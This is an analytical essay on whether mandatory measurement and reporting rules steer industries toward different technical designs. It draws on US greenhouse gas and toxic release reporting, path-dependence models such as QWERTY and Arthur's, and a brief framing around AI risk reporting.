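# Do early mandatory measurements steer which technical paths an industry takes?

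## What does it mean for a measurement rule to steer a technology?

Governments often make an industry measure something before they restrict it. American law has made factories tally the toxic chemicals they release, carmakers display how much fuel their cars burn, and large industrial plants report their greenhouse gases. Each of these duties includes a measurement requirement, which is a legal duty to measure something and record or report the result, but not to improve it. Supporters usually hope that once firms have to count a harm, engineers will design products and processes that cause less of it.

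Whether early mandatory measurements steer an industry's technical path is a long-standing question in environmental policy. It has recently become a practical question in artificial intelligence (AI), where new laws require some developers to report on severe risks. Much of that reporting draws on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can help cause severe harm, for example with weapons, through cyberattacks or by acting outside human control. Testers typically give the model tasks that stand in for steps toward such harm, and score how far it gets or how much it helps a person trying to complete them.

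The argument for measuring early is that some technologies become hard to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses the internet as its example. The internet's first engineers wrote protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained as the network became commercial, and according to the report, the chance to secure the foundations had passed. The episode is good evidence that early designs persist, but weaker evidence for measurement, because nobody had required the internet's builders to measure and report its security, and we can only guess what they would have done with the results.

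### Four steps that laws often bundle together

A single statute can make a firm measure a quantity, report the figure to a regulator, let the public see it, and keep it below a ceiling. Each of these requirements could affect a design differently. Measuring gives the firm's staff a number they may never have had. Confidential reporting gives the number to officials, who can use it to write later rules. Public disclosure, the publication of the results, gives it to customers, competitors and neighbours. A limit caps, bans or taxes the thing measured, which gives the firm a reason to reduce it whether or not anyone outside the firm knows the number.

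When all four arrive together and a design then changes, researchers can't tell which one caused the change. They can learn more from cases where the four are separated. The US greenhouse gas programme, for instance, left about two years between the first measurements and the first publication, and AI reporting laws differ over what developers must publish and what they may disclose only to a regulator.

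*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, draws a similar line. It uses the term "information-forcing regulation" only for rules that make someone generate and disclose information but impose no further burden based on what the information shows. Data that a firm submits to get a permit falls outside the definition, because an official will use it to decide the application.

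*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) compares public disclosure with standards and with market instruments such as taxes. A standard specifies whether and when a firm must change, and sometimes how. A tax puts a price on the activity but leaves the method open. Disclosure specifies none of this, so any pressure to change has to come from how people react to the figures. The study covers only systems that inform the public, so it offers little evidence about reports that only a regulator sees.

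### Four responses, and the one that counts as steering

Suppose a factory washes grease off metal parts with a toxic solvent and must now report how much of the solvent escapes. Its managers want a lower figure next year and have several ways to achieve it.

The cheapest way for a factory to lower the solvent releases it reports is to change the estimate. If it calculates releases from a formula, a different formula may yield a smaller number while the same amount of solvent escapes. The factory could also move the activity across the reporting boundary, the threshold or definition that decides who must report and what. For example, it could send its parts to a contractor too small to file a report, and the solvent would escape there instead, which is called leakage. A third option is to tune or treat the existing process by fitting lids to the tanks, repairing leaks, or capturing the vapour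 and burning it. Less solvent then reaches the air, but the factory still cleans metal in the same way. Finally, the factory could change the design by washing the parts in water and detergent or by making parts that never need degreasing.

Only a design change counts here as steering, because the claim at issue is that measurement can move a technology onto a different path. The ranking is therefore by distance from the design, not by public benefit. A good vapour trap may help the neighbours more than a half-finished redesign would, but it leaves the technology on the same path. One factory's switch to a new process is not enough to change an industry's design trajectory, the sequence of designs in which each builds on the last. Later engineers also have to use the new process as their starting point.

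A design can also change in the wrong direction. Fung and colleagues report that pollution disclosure led manufacturers to cut their overall releases, though some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, and others made only "paper" changes to estimates or definitions. Switching to a worse but unlisted solvent is a design change, but it is also gaming, because the score improves without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. Fung and colleagues say a disclosure system has *effects* when it changes behaviour, but is *effective* only when that change serves the policy's aim. For example, a shopper who reads the new nutrition label and picks biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has responded to the label without any benefit to their heart.

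### How a report could reach a designer

A published figure changes an engineer's design only through a series of steps that Fung and colleagues describe as an "action cycle". A law compels a firm to release information, users notice and weigh it, they act differently, and the firm notices the change and responds. If any step fails, the design stays as it was.

Most labels are meant for buyers. Since 1997 Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Studies reviewed by Fung and colleagues found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. The grade worked because diners saw it when choosing where to eat and understood it at a glance. Hospital report cards on medical errors have had no comparable success, since for most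 patients a doctor, an insurer or an emergency determines the choice of hospital. But restaurants didn't have to redesign anything to improve their grades. A kitchen can earn an A within days by washing hands and keeping out rodents. A carmaker that loses sales over a poor safety rating faces a design cycle of three to four years, which Fung and colleagues give as a reason why manufacturers may respond slowly.

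A firm's own managers may be just as important an audience. Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda (2004), in *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work*, surveyed plants in PROPER, an Indonesian programme that published ratings of factories' environmental performance. Their data suggest that teaching factory managers about their own emissions and the opportunities to cut them was a key way the programme reduced pollution. The survey also suggested that this internal effect operated together with outside pressure, and Afsah and colleagues cautioned that information which never leaves the plant may not be enough to bring about large reductions. Common measurements also let managers compare their plant with a competitor's, which can reveal that the competitor is already running a cleaner process profitably.

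The other outside readers are investors and local residents. Residents who know what a plant releases can bargain with its owners from a stronger position. Shareholders may read a high figure as a sign of poor management or future costs, but *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* is sceptical that their reaction changes what firms do. Early studies of the US toxics inventory, a public register of chemical releases, found that share prices fell when firms disclosed large releases. The falls were brief, though, and the changes that would have lowered the releases were often expensive, so firms had little reason to rebuild a production line in response.

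Finally, a firm that has to report a substance may suspect that the government will restrict it later, and may prefer to redesign on its own schedule. This suspicion is sometimes correct. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, listings under Proposition 65, a California law that requires warnings about hazardous chemicals, led directly to new state and federal rules. The article concludes that information rules are most promising when they work through the law in this way, and that persuasion and market pressure do not drive much environmental change.

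If that is right, measurement is harder to defend as a mild substitute for regulation, because a requirement that everybody expected to stay limited to measurement would lose most of its force. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures became public, but the manufacturers may have feared embarrassment, action by Congress, or both.

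### Why an early push can outweigh a later one

The idea that early measurement is especially valuable depends on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often, and Remington began making it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY keyboard. Competitors soon sold machines that had no typebars to jam, and some used a layout whose middle row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

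QWERTY still won, which David attributes to touch typing. Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and its inventors adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Because a typist's skill had to match the machine's layout, each additional QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each additional machine made the skill more worth learning. Retraining typists was costly, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so the manufacturers adapted. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

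Economists still dispute the QWERTY story. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its later rival, the Dvorak layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, write that David's article left many readers with two misconceptions. If the critics are right, QWERTY may still be an example of a small early lead growing into dominance, but it is not evidence that such a lead can keep out a better design, which is what a regulator would most want to know. Nuclear power is a case closer to public policy. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (online 2009), argues that reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate the market, although many considered them inferior to other types, largely because the US Navy adopted and developed them early.

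The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He showed that when each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can lock an economy into one of them, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may then fail to move it to another. A small example in the form of his model shows how this happens.

Suppose that firms choose, one after another, between design A and design B. Half lean toward each, and they arrive in random order. A firm gets 8.5 points from the design it leans toward and 4 from the other. It also gets one point for every earlier adopter of the design it picks, because those adopters have found the faults and trained the suppliers. Until one design leads by five adopters, each firm picks the design it leans toward. Once A leads by five, even firms that lean toward B get more points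 from A, so every later firm chooses A. If B gets five ahead first, every later firm chooses B.

Now suppose a regulator publishes a safety score on which B does well, and the good score is worth two points to any firm that picks B. Eleven firms choose in a fixed order, three that lean toward B followed by eight that lean toward A. Without the score, three adopt B and eight adopt A, so A wins. With the score in place from the start, the fourth firm compares 8.5 points for A with 9 points for B (B's basic 4, plus 2 for the score, plus 3 for the earlier adopters). It picks B, and so does every firm after it, so B wins even though the firms and their order are the same.

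Suppose instead that the regulator publishes the score after the thirteenth firm. By then A has ten adopters and B has three. A firm that leans toward B compares 14 points for A with 13.5 for B, including the score, and picks A. The two points that decided the outcome at the fourth firm no longer change any firm's choice, and the gap widens with each adoption.

A different order of arrival could produce a different winner, so the general finding is a probability. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the race as a random walk between two points of no return. B's chance of winning equals the distance from the current position to A's point of no return, divided by the distance between the two points. With the score, A needs a lead of seven instead of five to reach its point of no return, and B needs a lead of three instead of five.

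| A's lead when the score appears | B's chance without the score | B's chance with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 10% |
| 7 or more | 0% | 0% |

The score adds 20 percentage points to B's chances at a lead of zero, three or five, but two adoptions later it adds nothing. In the model, its effect depends on how far ahead the leading design is. An industry's age is only a rough guide to that lead, so a regulator could act early in the industry's life and still be too late.

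The example assumes its most important number, the two points. Whether a published score is worth anything to the firms that choose designs depends on the channels described above. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the later article, describes other limits of the model. Firms in the model consider only present payoffs, and nobody can promote a technology by cutting its price. If the benefits of experience level off, two designs can share the market indefinitely. Some technologies also become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, costs more once the good dam sites are gone. In such markets, late incentives still work and timing matters little. Path dependence therefore has to be established for each industry.

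Arthur recommends that a government with a clear favourite tilt the process toward it at the outset. He adds that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to ascertain, which is a reason both for and against measuring early. An early score pushes the industry toward designs that score well. If the regulator chose the wrong quantity to measure because little was yet known, that push can lock in a high-scoring design instead of a safer one.

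### What would show that the rule caused the change

A design that changes after a measurement requirement takes effect may have changed for other reasons, such as a shift in fuel prices, an expired patent or another new law. The usual way to separate these influences is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Suppose that factories covered by a reporting law cut their solvent use from 100 tonnes to 70, while similar factories outside the law cut theirs from 100 to 80. The covered factories cut their use by 30 tonnes, but they would probably have cut it by 20 without the law, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 10 tonnes.

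The calculation is sound only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. This assumption is more plausible if they followed the same trend for years beforehand, and less plausible if the law singled out the worst polluters, who had the most room to improve. *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (López, Sterner and Afsah, 2004) used a comparison of this general kind to study PROPER, comparing changes in the concentration of pollutants in emissions at participating Indonesian plants with changes in a control group. Better treatment units and new production processes both lower that concentration, so even a perfect estimate of the program's effect on it could not show whether anyone had redesigned a factory.

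This difficulty is general, because all four responses ranked earlier can lower the reported number. To find steering, a researcher has to look at the designs themselves: the equipment firms bought, the ingredients they used and the patents they filed. The dates a study covers matter just as much. A comparison that starts on publication day will miss part of the effect if firms act a year earlier, as the American manufacturers promised to do, and a study that ends after two years will find nothing if a product takes four years to design. If the covered firms also faced a limit at the same time, or had good reason to expect one, the comparison measures the combined effect of the reporting duty and the actual or expected limit.

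Leakage also inflates the estimate. When covered factories hand their dirty work to exempt ones, the covered group improves and the exempt group gets worse, so the comparison counts the same shift twice as a success. Path dependence produces the opposite error. If a reporting law tips an industry toward a new design, suppliers will soon sell that design to everyone, including firms that never had to report. The difference between the two groups then shrinks, and the estimated effect is small even though the rule steered the whole industry. A null result is evidence against steering only if the exempt firms kept their old designs.

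## Did greenhouse gas reporting change how industrial plants are built and run?

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program separates measurement, publication and limits better than most laws do. Large industrial plants started measuring their emissions in 2010, the public first saw the figures in 2012, and most of the plants have never faced a federal cap or price on carbon. Studies of the programme find that emissions, or emissions per unit of output, fell by 7 or 8 percent relative to those of comparable plants, but they offer much less evidence that the plants changed their designs.

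### Who reports, and which limits they expected

In December 2007 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) money to write a reporting rule for large emitters. The rule applies to individual plants rather than whole companies. Most kinds of plant must report if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. That is roughly the emissions from a year of energy use in 2,200 homes (Tomar 2023, *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*). In 2010 the rule covered more than 6,200 plants, which together produced about half of US emissions.

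Plants report their emissions of each gas separately, often for each boiler or furnace, using methods the EPA prescribes. For burning fuel, the simplest method multiplies the mass of fuel by a standard factor. The strictest, which applies to larger units, requires an instrument that measures the exhaust continuously and costs between $25,000 and $75,000. Plants certify their own reports, and the EPA checks them electronically. It can fine a plant up to $37,500 a day for failing to report or for falsifying a report, although Tomar notes that it had not yet taken any enforcement action.

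| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2007 | Congress funds the rule |
| 10 April 2009 | The EPA proposes it |
| 30 October 2009 | The EPA issues the final rule |
| 1 January 2010 | Plants begin measuring |
| 30 September 2011 | First reports fall due |
| 11 January 2012 | The EPA publishes the 2010 figures |

The programme's main purpose was to supply data for later rules, including a possible price on emissions. The EPA also hoped that publishing the data would itself encourage firms to cut emissions, as it believed the US toxics inventory had done. In 2008 and early 2009 firms had good reason to expect a price on emissions. The House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and by the end of 2010 it had no realistic chance of passing.

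A few states priced carbon, and from 2011 the EPA required some very large new or expanded plants to control greenhouse gases as a condition of their permits. Later federal standards covered vehicles and power plants. The *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), finalised in February 2026, removed the legal basis for the vehicle standards and repealed them. That September, according to the EPA (2026), the agency repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. An ordinary cement works or paper mill has therefore measured its emissions since 2010 without paying a federal carbon price.

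### Emissions fell after publication

To measure the effect of publication, Tomar compared US plants with similar plants in Canada, where nothing changed in 2012. Canadian plants emitting more than 100,000 tonnes had disclosed their emissions since 2004. The two countries share energy markets, and their economies tend to grow and slow together. Tomar left out power plants, which already faced detailed reporting rules, along with waste sites, public bodies and all plants in California, where environmental law is unusually strict. That left about 13,000 annual reports from US plants and 1,500 from Canadian ones, covering 2010 to 2013.

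Plant emissions in the US and Canada moved together from 2010 to 2011. After the first publication, US plants cut theirs by 7.9 percent relative to Canadian plants, and the gap was still widening in 2013. The standard error implies a wide plausible range, roughly 2 to 14 percent. The estimate controls for separate trends in each industry and for the regional price of natural gas. The gas price matters because American shale gas was displacing dirtier fuels in the same years.

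Tomar found little sign that plants lowered their emissions by producing less or by moving production abroad. Cuts were concentrated in industries that are hard to move, such as cement, glass and pipelines, while industries that could relocate more easily showed almost no effect. Plants do not publish their output, so Tomar estimated it from pollutants that come from the production process rather than from burning fuel. At a pulp mill, for example, the chemical treatment of wood chips gives off fumes roughly in proportion to the amount of pulp produced. If carbon dioxide falls relative to those fumes, the mill is probably burning less fuel, or cleaner fuel, for each tonne of pulp. By this measure, emissions per unit of output fell by about 7 percent, but the result is not statistically significant with every control included.

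Tomar attributes the cuts to benchmarking, in which managers compare their plants with others in the same industry. A cement plant manager usually knows roughly how much cement a local competitor makes. Once the competitor's emissions are public, the manager can work out which plant burns more fuel per tonne of cement.

The delay in publication made it possible to test this idea. During 2012, managers could see other plants' figures for 2010 but not for 2011. Plants that looked carbon-intensive in the 2010 data made larger cuts in 2012, but a plant's position in the 2011 data did not help predict its cuts. If inefficient plants had been catching up for reasons unrelated to publication, the 2011 figures should have predicted the cuts better because they were more recent. Cuts were also larger at plants whose owners regularly looked up rivals' financial filings. The spread of emissions within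 industries narrowed by 20 to 31 percent.

### Better-run plants or different plants?

Plants responded quickly, which suggests that much of the response was tuning existing equipment. Maintenance and calibration can produce results within a year, while converting complex equipment to a new fuel takes longer. Tomar gives the example of a boiler at Watervliet Arsenal in New York State, where engineers fitted new sensors and a combustion control system in three days and cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 4 percent without changing the fuel or the way it was burned.

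There are some signs of larger changes. After publication, capital spending by the plants' owners rose by 2.5 percent of their assets relative to Canadian firms, a large increase for companies that typically spend about 8 percent of assets. But the accounts cover all of a company's business, including abroad, so they do not show what it bought. The increase also fades over a longer period, which would fit a one-off round of investment.

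Tomar's most direct evidence on design comes from an EPA inventory that lists the fuel-burning processes at each plant, down to the type of boiler and coal. Tomar scored how similar each plant was to others in its industry and state by dividing the number of processes they shared by the number of different processes they used in total. Suppose one plant runs a coal boiler and a gas furnace, and another runs a gas boiler and a gas furnace. They share one of three processes, so their score is one third. If the first plant replaces its coal boiler with a gas boiler, they share both processes and the score rises to one.

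Between 2010 and 2013, the average plant's similarity score rose by about 10 percent. Plants became 6.3 percent more similar to low-carbon plants and 3.4 percent less similar to high-carbon ones. This looks like real design change, since a plant cannot make its set of boilers more like another plant's just by adjusting the ones it has.

The finding is fragile, though. The 10 percent figure is an average of percentage changes, and plants that started out very different from their neighbours contribute most to it. The average score barely moved, from 0.281 to 0.276. Tomar had no equivalent Canadian data, so cheap natural gas could have produced the same convergence without any reporting rule. Plants that moved towards their low-carbon neighbours cut emissions by a further 6.8 percent, but the difference is not statistically significant. Emissions also fell across the many plants whose listed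 processes did not change.

Even if the convergence is real, the plants were adopting equipment that their neighbours already had. A mill that copies a neighbour's gas boiler changes its own design, but in Arthur's model it only adds one more adopter to an existing technology. Benchmarking can move the worst plants towards the best current practice, but it gives companies no reason to build anything cleaner than the cleanest plant in the published data.

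### What measuring did without publication

Tomar also asked whether plants cut their emissions in 2010 and 2011, when they were measuring them but the public could not see the results. Answering this requires emissions figures from before 2010, which most plants did not have. The 7.9 percent result does not need them, because it uses only emissions that plants reported from 2010 onwards.

To fill the gap, Tomar estimated carbon dioxide emissions from those of carbon monoxide, a toxic gas that plants already had to report. Burning the same fuel under the same conditions produces the two gases in a constant ratio. For example, if a type of boiler emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of carbon monoxide, a plant whose boilers of that type emitted 40 tonnes of carbon monoxide in 2009 probably emitted about 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from them. Tomar began with ratios from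 earlier engineering work, adjusted them to fit what plants reported for both gases in 2014, and applied them to 2008 through 2013.

On these estimates, US emissions did not fall significantly relative to Canadian emissions when measuring began, but they fell by 11.2 percent after publication. The confidence interval for the measuring period runs from a 3.1 percent fall to an 11 percent rise, so a fall as large as the later one is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

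The estimates are rough, explaining only 42 percent of the variation in plants' actual emissions when Tomar tests them on data not used to build the model. Much of this error is harmless because the analysis compares each plant with itself, and an estimate that is always a third too high still gives the right percentage change. Errors that change over time are harmful. For example, if a technician adjusts a burner so that fuel burns more completely, carbon monoxide can fall greatly while carbon dioxide stays about the same, and the method would show a cut in greenhouse gases that never happened. New pollution controls on a chimney could have a similar effect.

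Two further checks support the same conclusion but don't settle it. A plant's carbon intensity in 2010 did not predict its cuts in 2011, though it might have if managers had acted on their own measurements. Tomar also examined figures that large companies had volunteered to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit survey. These showed no clear drop in 2010 and 2011, but the most careful version of the test found no clear drop after 2012 either, so the figures don't establish a difference between the two periods.

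Timing limits what can be concluded from this result more than statistical uncertainty does. The first reports were not due until the end of September 2011, so the EPA held most of the data for only about fifteen weeks before publishing them. That is far too short to learn what confidential reporting to a regulator can achieve, especially if the regulator would normally use the data to write rules. Firms had also known since April 2009 that the figures would become public, so the period does not isolate the effect of measurement. Tomar shows that two years of measuring, with publication expected, produced no large cut in emissions. This fits the warning by Afsah and colleagues about information that never leaves the plant.

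### Power plants and the plants next door

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied the power plants that Tomar left out and found that those subject to the programme lowered their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent. As Tomar points out, the plants' emissions figures were already available elsewhere, so measurement cannot explain the reduction. The programme made the figures easier to find and compare.

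A power company can lower a plant's emission rate without rebuilding anything if it runs a gas unit for more hours and a coal unit for fewer. Falling gas prices in these years gave companies a reason to do this even without the reporting requirement. A company can also move generation to another plant. Yang and colleagues found that companies which owned both reporting and exempt plants shifted emissions between them, reducing the disclosed figures.

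A company can lower its reported emissions without lowering its total by moving work to a plant that is too small to report. For example, it might have one plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year and another that emits 20,000, which is below the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold. If it moves work that emits 4,000 tonnes from the first to the second, the second plant still doesn't have to report. The company's reported emissions fall by 4 percent, but its total stays at 120,000 tonnes. A comparison with exempt plants would also count the shift twice, as a decrease at the first plant and an increase at the second.

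Researchers later found that the reduction disappears when they add up emissions across the whole firm, which suggests that this leakage was large enough to matter. If so, the plant-level estimate mostly reflects where companies chose to generate their electricity. Leakage is less likely to distort Tomar's results because the comparison plants are in Canada, but US owners could still have moved work to small domestic plants that did not report, and the tests for offshoring would not necessarily catch this. Tomar also found that emissions at plants that eventually left the programme had fallen by a third, which could reflect real cuts, shrinking production or work that moved elsewhere.

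Leakage of this kind depends on having another plant that can take over the work. An electricity company with several plants on one grid can shift output between them from hour to hour. Shifting production is harder for a cement maker because cement is heavy to ship, and Tomar found the largest cuts in industries like cement.

### Britain's company reports

Britain has used a different form of disclosure since late 2013, requiring listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar and colleagues, 2021) found that affected firms' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to those of other European firms. Tomar cites the same work as finding a 14 percent fall, and gives 12 percent for another study of the British rule by Jouvenot and Krueger, so the size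 of the effect is uncertain.

The plants in the comparison were already measuring and publishing their emissions under the European Union's carbon market, which also made them pay for those emissions. The British rule additionally required companies to publish their total emissions in a document that directors sign and shareholders receive. The comparison can therefore show the effect of added publicity on plants whose emissions were already limited, but not the effect of measurement in an industry without a limit. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for electricity generation in April 2013, so any estimate that includes power stations has to separate the effect of that price from the effect of the reports.

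Cutting emissions does not seem to have cost the British or American plants much. Downar and colleagues found no significant change in British firms' gross margins, the share of revenue left after production costs, and Tomar found none among US firms. This is more consistent with firms finding cheap ways to save fuel than with many of them replacing working production lines early.

### Did reporting lead firms to invent cleaner technology?

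Emissions are a poor guide to plant design, so the most useful study for this question looks at patents. *Grow in the Sun* (Chen, Hsieh and Hsu, 2025) ranked listed US companies by their estimated 2005 carbon dioxide emissions, using a version of the carbon monoxide method. It split each industry into four groups, from the lightest emitters to the heaviest, and counted the low-carbon patents each company filed between 2002 and 2014.

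From 2008 onwards, each step up the emissions ranking went with about 3.5 percent more low-carbon patents, or 0.21 extra patents per company per year, so the heaviest emitters gained roughly 11 percent relative to the lightest. Later inventors also cited these patents more often, which suggests that companies were not just filing trivial patents to raise their counts. Companies could hardly have labelled ordinary inventions as green to impress investors, because the category the researchers used did not exist for most of the period, and the patent office assigned patents to it afterwards.

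Heavy emitters produced the new work mainly by hiring more inventors with low-carbon experience. The output of the inventors they already employed did not change significantly. This hiring is closer to a change of technical path than anything in the emissions data, because a company that has hired specialists in a technology will probably keep developing it.

Companies that patent new technology don't necessarily change their own plants. They never use many of the inventions they patent, and they sell others to customers. A manufacturer that patents a better wind turbine may help reduce emissions elsewhere without changing its own factory.

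The larger problem is that it is unclear what the companies were responding to. Chen and colleagues date the programme from the funding act of December 2007, two years before measurement began and four years before the data were published, so the first patents in the surge cannot have come from studying the new data. Companies must have been preparing for something, which could have been either the reports or the carbon price that many people expected to follow them.

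There is strong evidence that firms expected a carbon price. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. A Senate committee approved a cap-and-trade bill on 5 December, three weeks before the funding act, and both main candidates in the 2008 presidential election supported cap and trade. Chen and colleagues reply that the act surprised firms, which thought a national reporting duty unlikely because earlier climate bills had failed in 2003 and 2005. But a surprise reporting duty would also have changed how likely firms thought a carbon price was, since the data were meant to help write carbon pricing rules.

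The placebo tests do not separate the effect of the reporting rule from that of a carbon price. Patents on other green technologies, such as adapting water supplies, did not rise significantly, so general enthusiasm for the environment is an unlikely cause. Companies that were more exposed to oil prices or the stock market did not file more low-carbon patents, which counts against the financial crisis as a cause. But a carbon price would produce the same pattern as the reporting rule, because it would also favour low-carbon patents over water patents and would cost the heaviest emitters in each industry the most.

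The evidence from share prices has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found that investors valued low-carbon patents granted just after the funding act much more highly than those granted just before it. But one week before the act, President Bush had signed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which raised fuel-economy standards and required far more biofuel, so investors may have been responding to that law instead. The researchers themselves suggest that the market was responding to "perceived regulatory risks".

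They also report that estimated emissions fell at the companies that were patenting more, and offer this as evidence against greenwashing. The implied fall is about 27 percent for each step up the ranking, which is suspiciously large next to Tomar's 7.9 percent. The test includes only one year before the event, 2005, and the researchers used that same year to rank the companies. Any company with unusually high emissions that year would be placed in a high group and then appear to improve as its emissions returned to normal. This problem doesn't affect the patent counts, which cover six years before 2008.

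The study makes a good case that heavy emitters turned towards inventing low-carbon technology as federal climate policy seemed to be getting closer. The reporting rule was part of that policy and may have made the rest believable. It is unknown how much the rule would have achieved in a country where nobody expected a carbon price.

### Investors or lawmakers?

The studies disagree about who put pressure on the firms. Yang and colleagues found a stronger effect at power plants owned by publicly traded companies, and concluded that pressure from shareholders or the public was a main reason for the effect. Chen and colleagues found that the rise in patents was concentrated among companies with heavily traded options and other signs of efficient share pricing, and among companies with close competitors.

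Tomar found almost no evidence that investors put pressure on companies. When the EPA published its first figures, the share prices of high-emission and low-emission companies moved together. The holdings of green investment funds and the resolutions that shareholders proposed also gave no strong evidence of pressure. Emissions fell more at plants whose owners were not listed on a stock market, the opposite of the pattern in the power industry, but Tomar puts little weight on this comparison. Investors had shown little interest in the rule when the EPA was writing it. Of 766 letters the agency received about plants that burn fuel, most came from manufacturers who objected to the burden, and none came from investors.

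The findings may differ partly because the studies addressed different questions. Investors could have marked down heavy emitters in 2008 even if share prices did not move in January 2012. The difference between listed and unlisted power companies also has another possible explanation. If listed companies tend to own more plants, they have more places to shift their emissions, so the larger fall at their reporting plants could be leakage rather than a response to shareholder pressure.

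Tomar's evidence for political pressure is more consistent, though not overwhelming. Plants in states whose senators had voted for climate legislation more often cut their emissions by a further 5.1 percent after publication, but this difference is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. When a state's senators changed, or changed how they voted, emissions moved in the expected direction, and the link was stronger once the figures were public. Cuts were also larger at plants whose owners had donated to the local member of the House of Representatives, perhaps because those companies followed politics closely or wanted to make a politician they supported look good. This evidence is less reliable than the main result because companies choose where to build and which politicians to support.

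The threat of legislation still seemed to matter in 2012, even though the cap-and-trade bill had failed. Managers may have thought that a new bill would come eventually, and that a plant with visibly poor figures would be an easy target. If so, they cared how their plants ranked in the published data because they expected regulation. Investors may have added to the pressure in some industries, but the evidence that they drove the cuts is weak.

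### The programme in 2026

In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending most of the programme. Its *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* would remove the reporting duty for most kinds of source and suspend it for most of the oil and gas industry until reporting year 2034. The EPA (2025) said that if it adopted the proposal unchanged, no industry would have to report its emissions for 2025.

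The EPA did not finish its proposed repeal in time for the usual reporting deadline of 31 March. In February 2026, its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for the 2025 reports to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal to later decisions. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, wrote that about 8,200 large emitters were required to report and that the agency expected to complete the repeal by October.

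Tomar's results are evidence against the US EPA's statement that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment", quoted in ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*. Some companies that have to report also see a use for the data. In August 2026, Santarsiero's *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* described an oil and gas industry that was pressing for weaker methane reporting while trying to save the federal system it relies on.

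Researchers could in principle use a repeal of the reporting requirement to learn whether plants' changes would last. Plants that replaced equipment should keep most of their emissions reductions, while those that only adjusted their existing equipment may return to higher emissions. But researchers would need emissions data from each plant, which the repeal would stop the EPA from collecting.

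## Did the US toxics inventory make factories redesign their processes?

The Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's precedent for publishing greenhouse gas figures, has required American factories to report their toxic chemical releases every year since 1987. Reported releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999. Some of that decline did not reflect a real drop in releases, and ordinary regulation probably caused much of the rest. Some factories did redesign their processes, but there is little evidence that they did so because the figures were published.

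### What factories had to count

In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which mostly dealt with preparing for accidents. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes the toxics inventory as a last-minute addition to the act that few people noticed. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest in it, because publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits with strict penalties.

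The inventory covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. For each of these chemicals, a plant reported how much it released to air, water and land, injected underground, or sent elsewhere for disposal. Most of these releases were deliberate and legal. The list began with just over 300 chemicals and had grown to more than 600 by 1995, which was still under 1 percent of the chemicals registered with the EPA.

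Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so the inventory's measurement requirement is looser than the greenhouse gas programme's. A common method is subtraction. If a plant buys 50,000 pounds of solvent, ships 30,000 pounds in its products and sends 15,000 pounds to a recycler, it assumes that the other 5,000 pounds evaporated. A 2 percent error in the amount shipped would make the estimated release wrong by 12 percent.

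Plants first counted their releases for 1987 and filed the reports in 1988. The public saw the figures in 1989. Researchers usually start with the 1988 data because the 1987 data are unreliable. From 1991, plants also had to report how much waste they recycled or treated, and any source reduction projects, which change a process so that it creates less waste.

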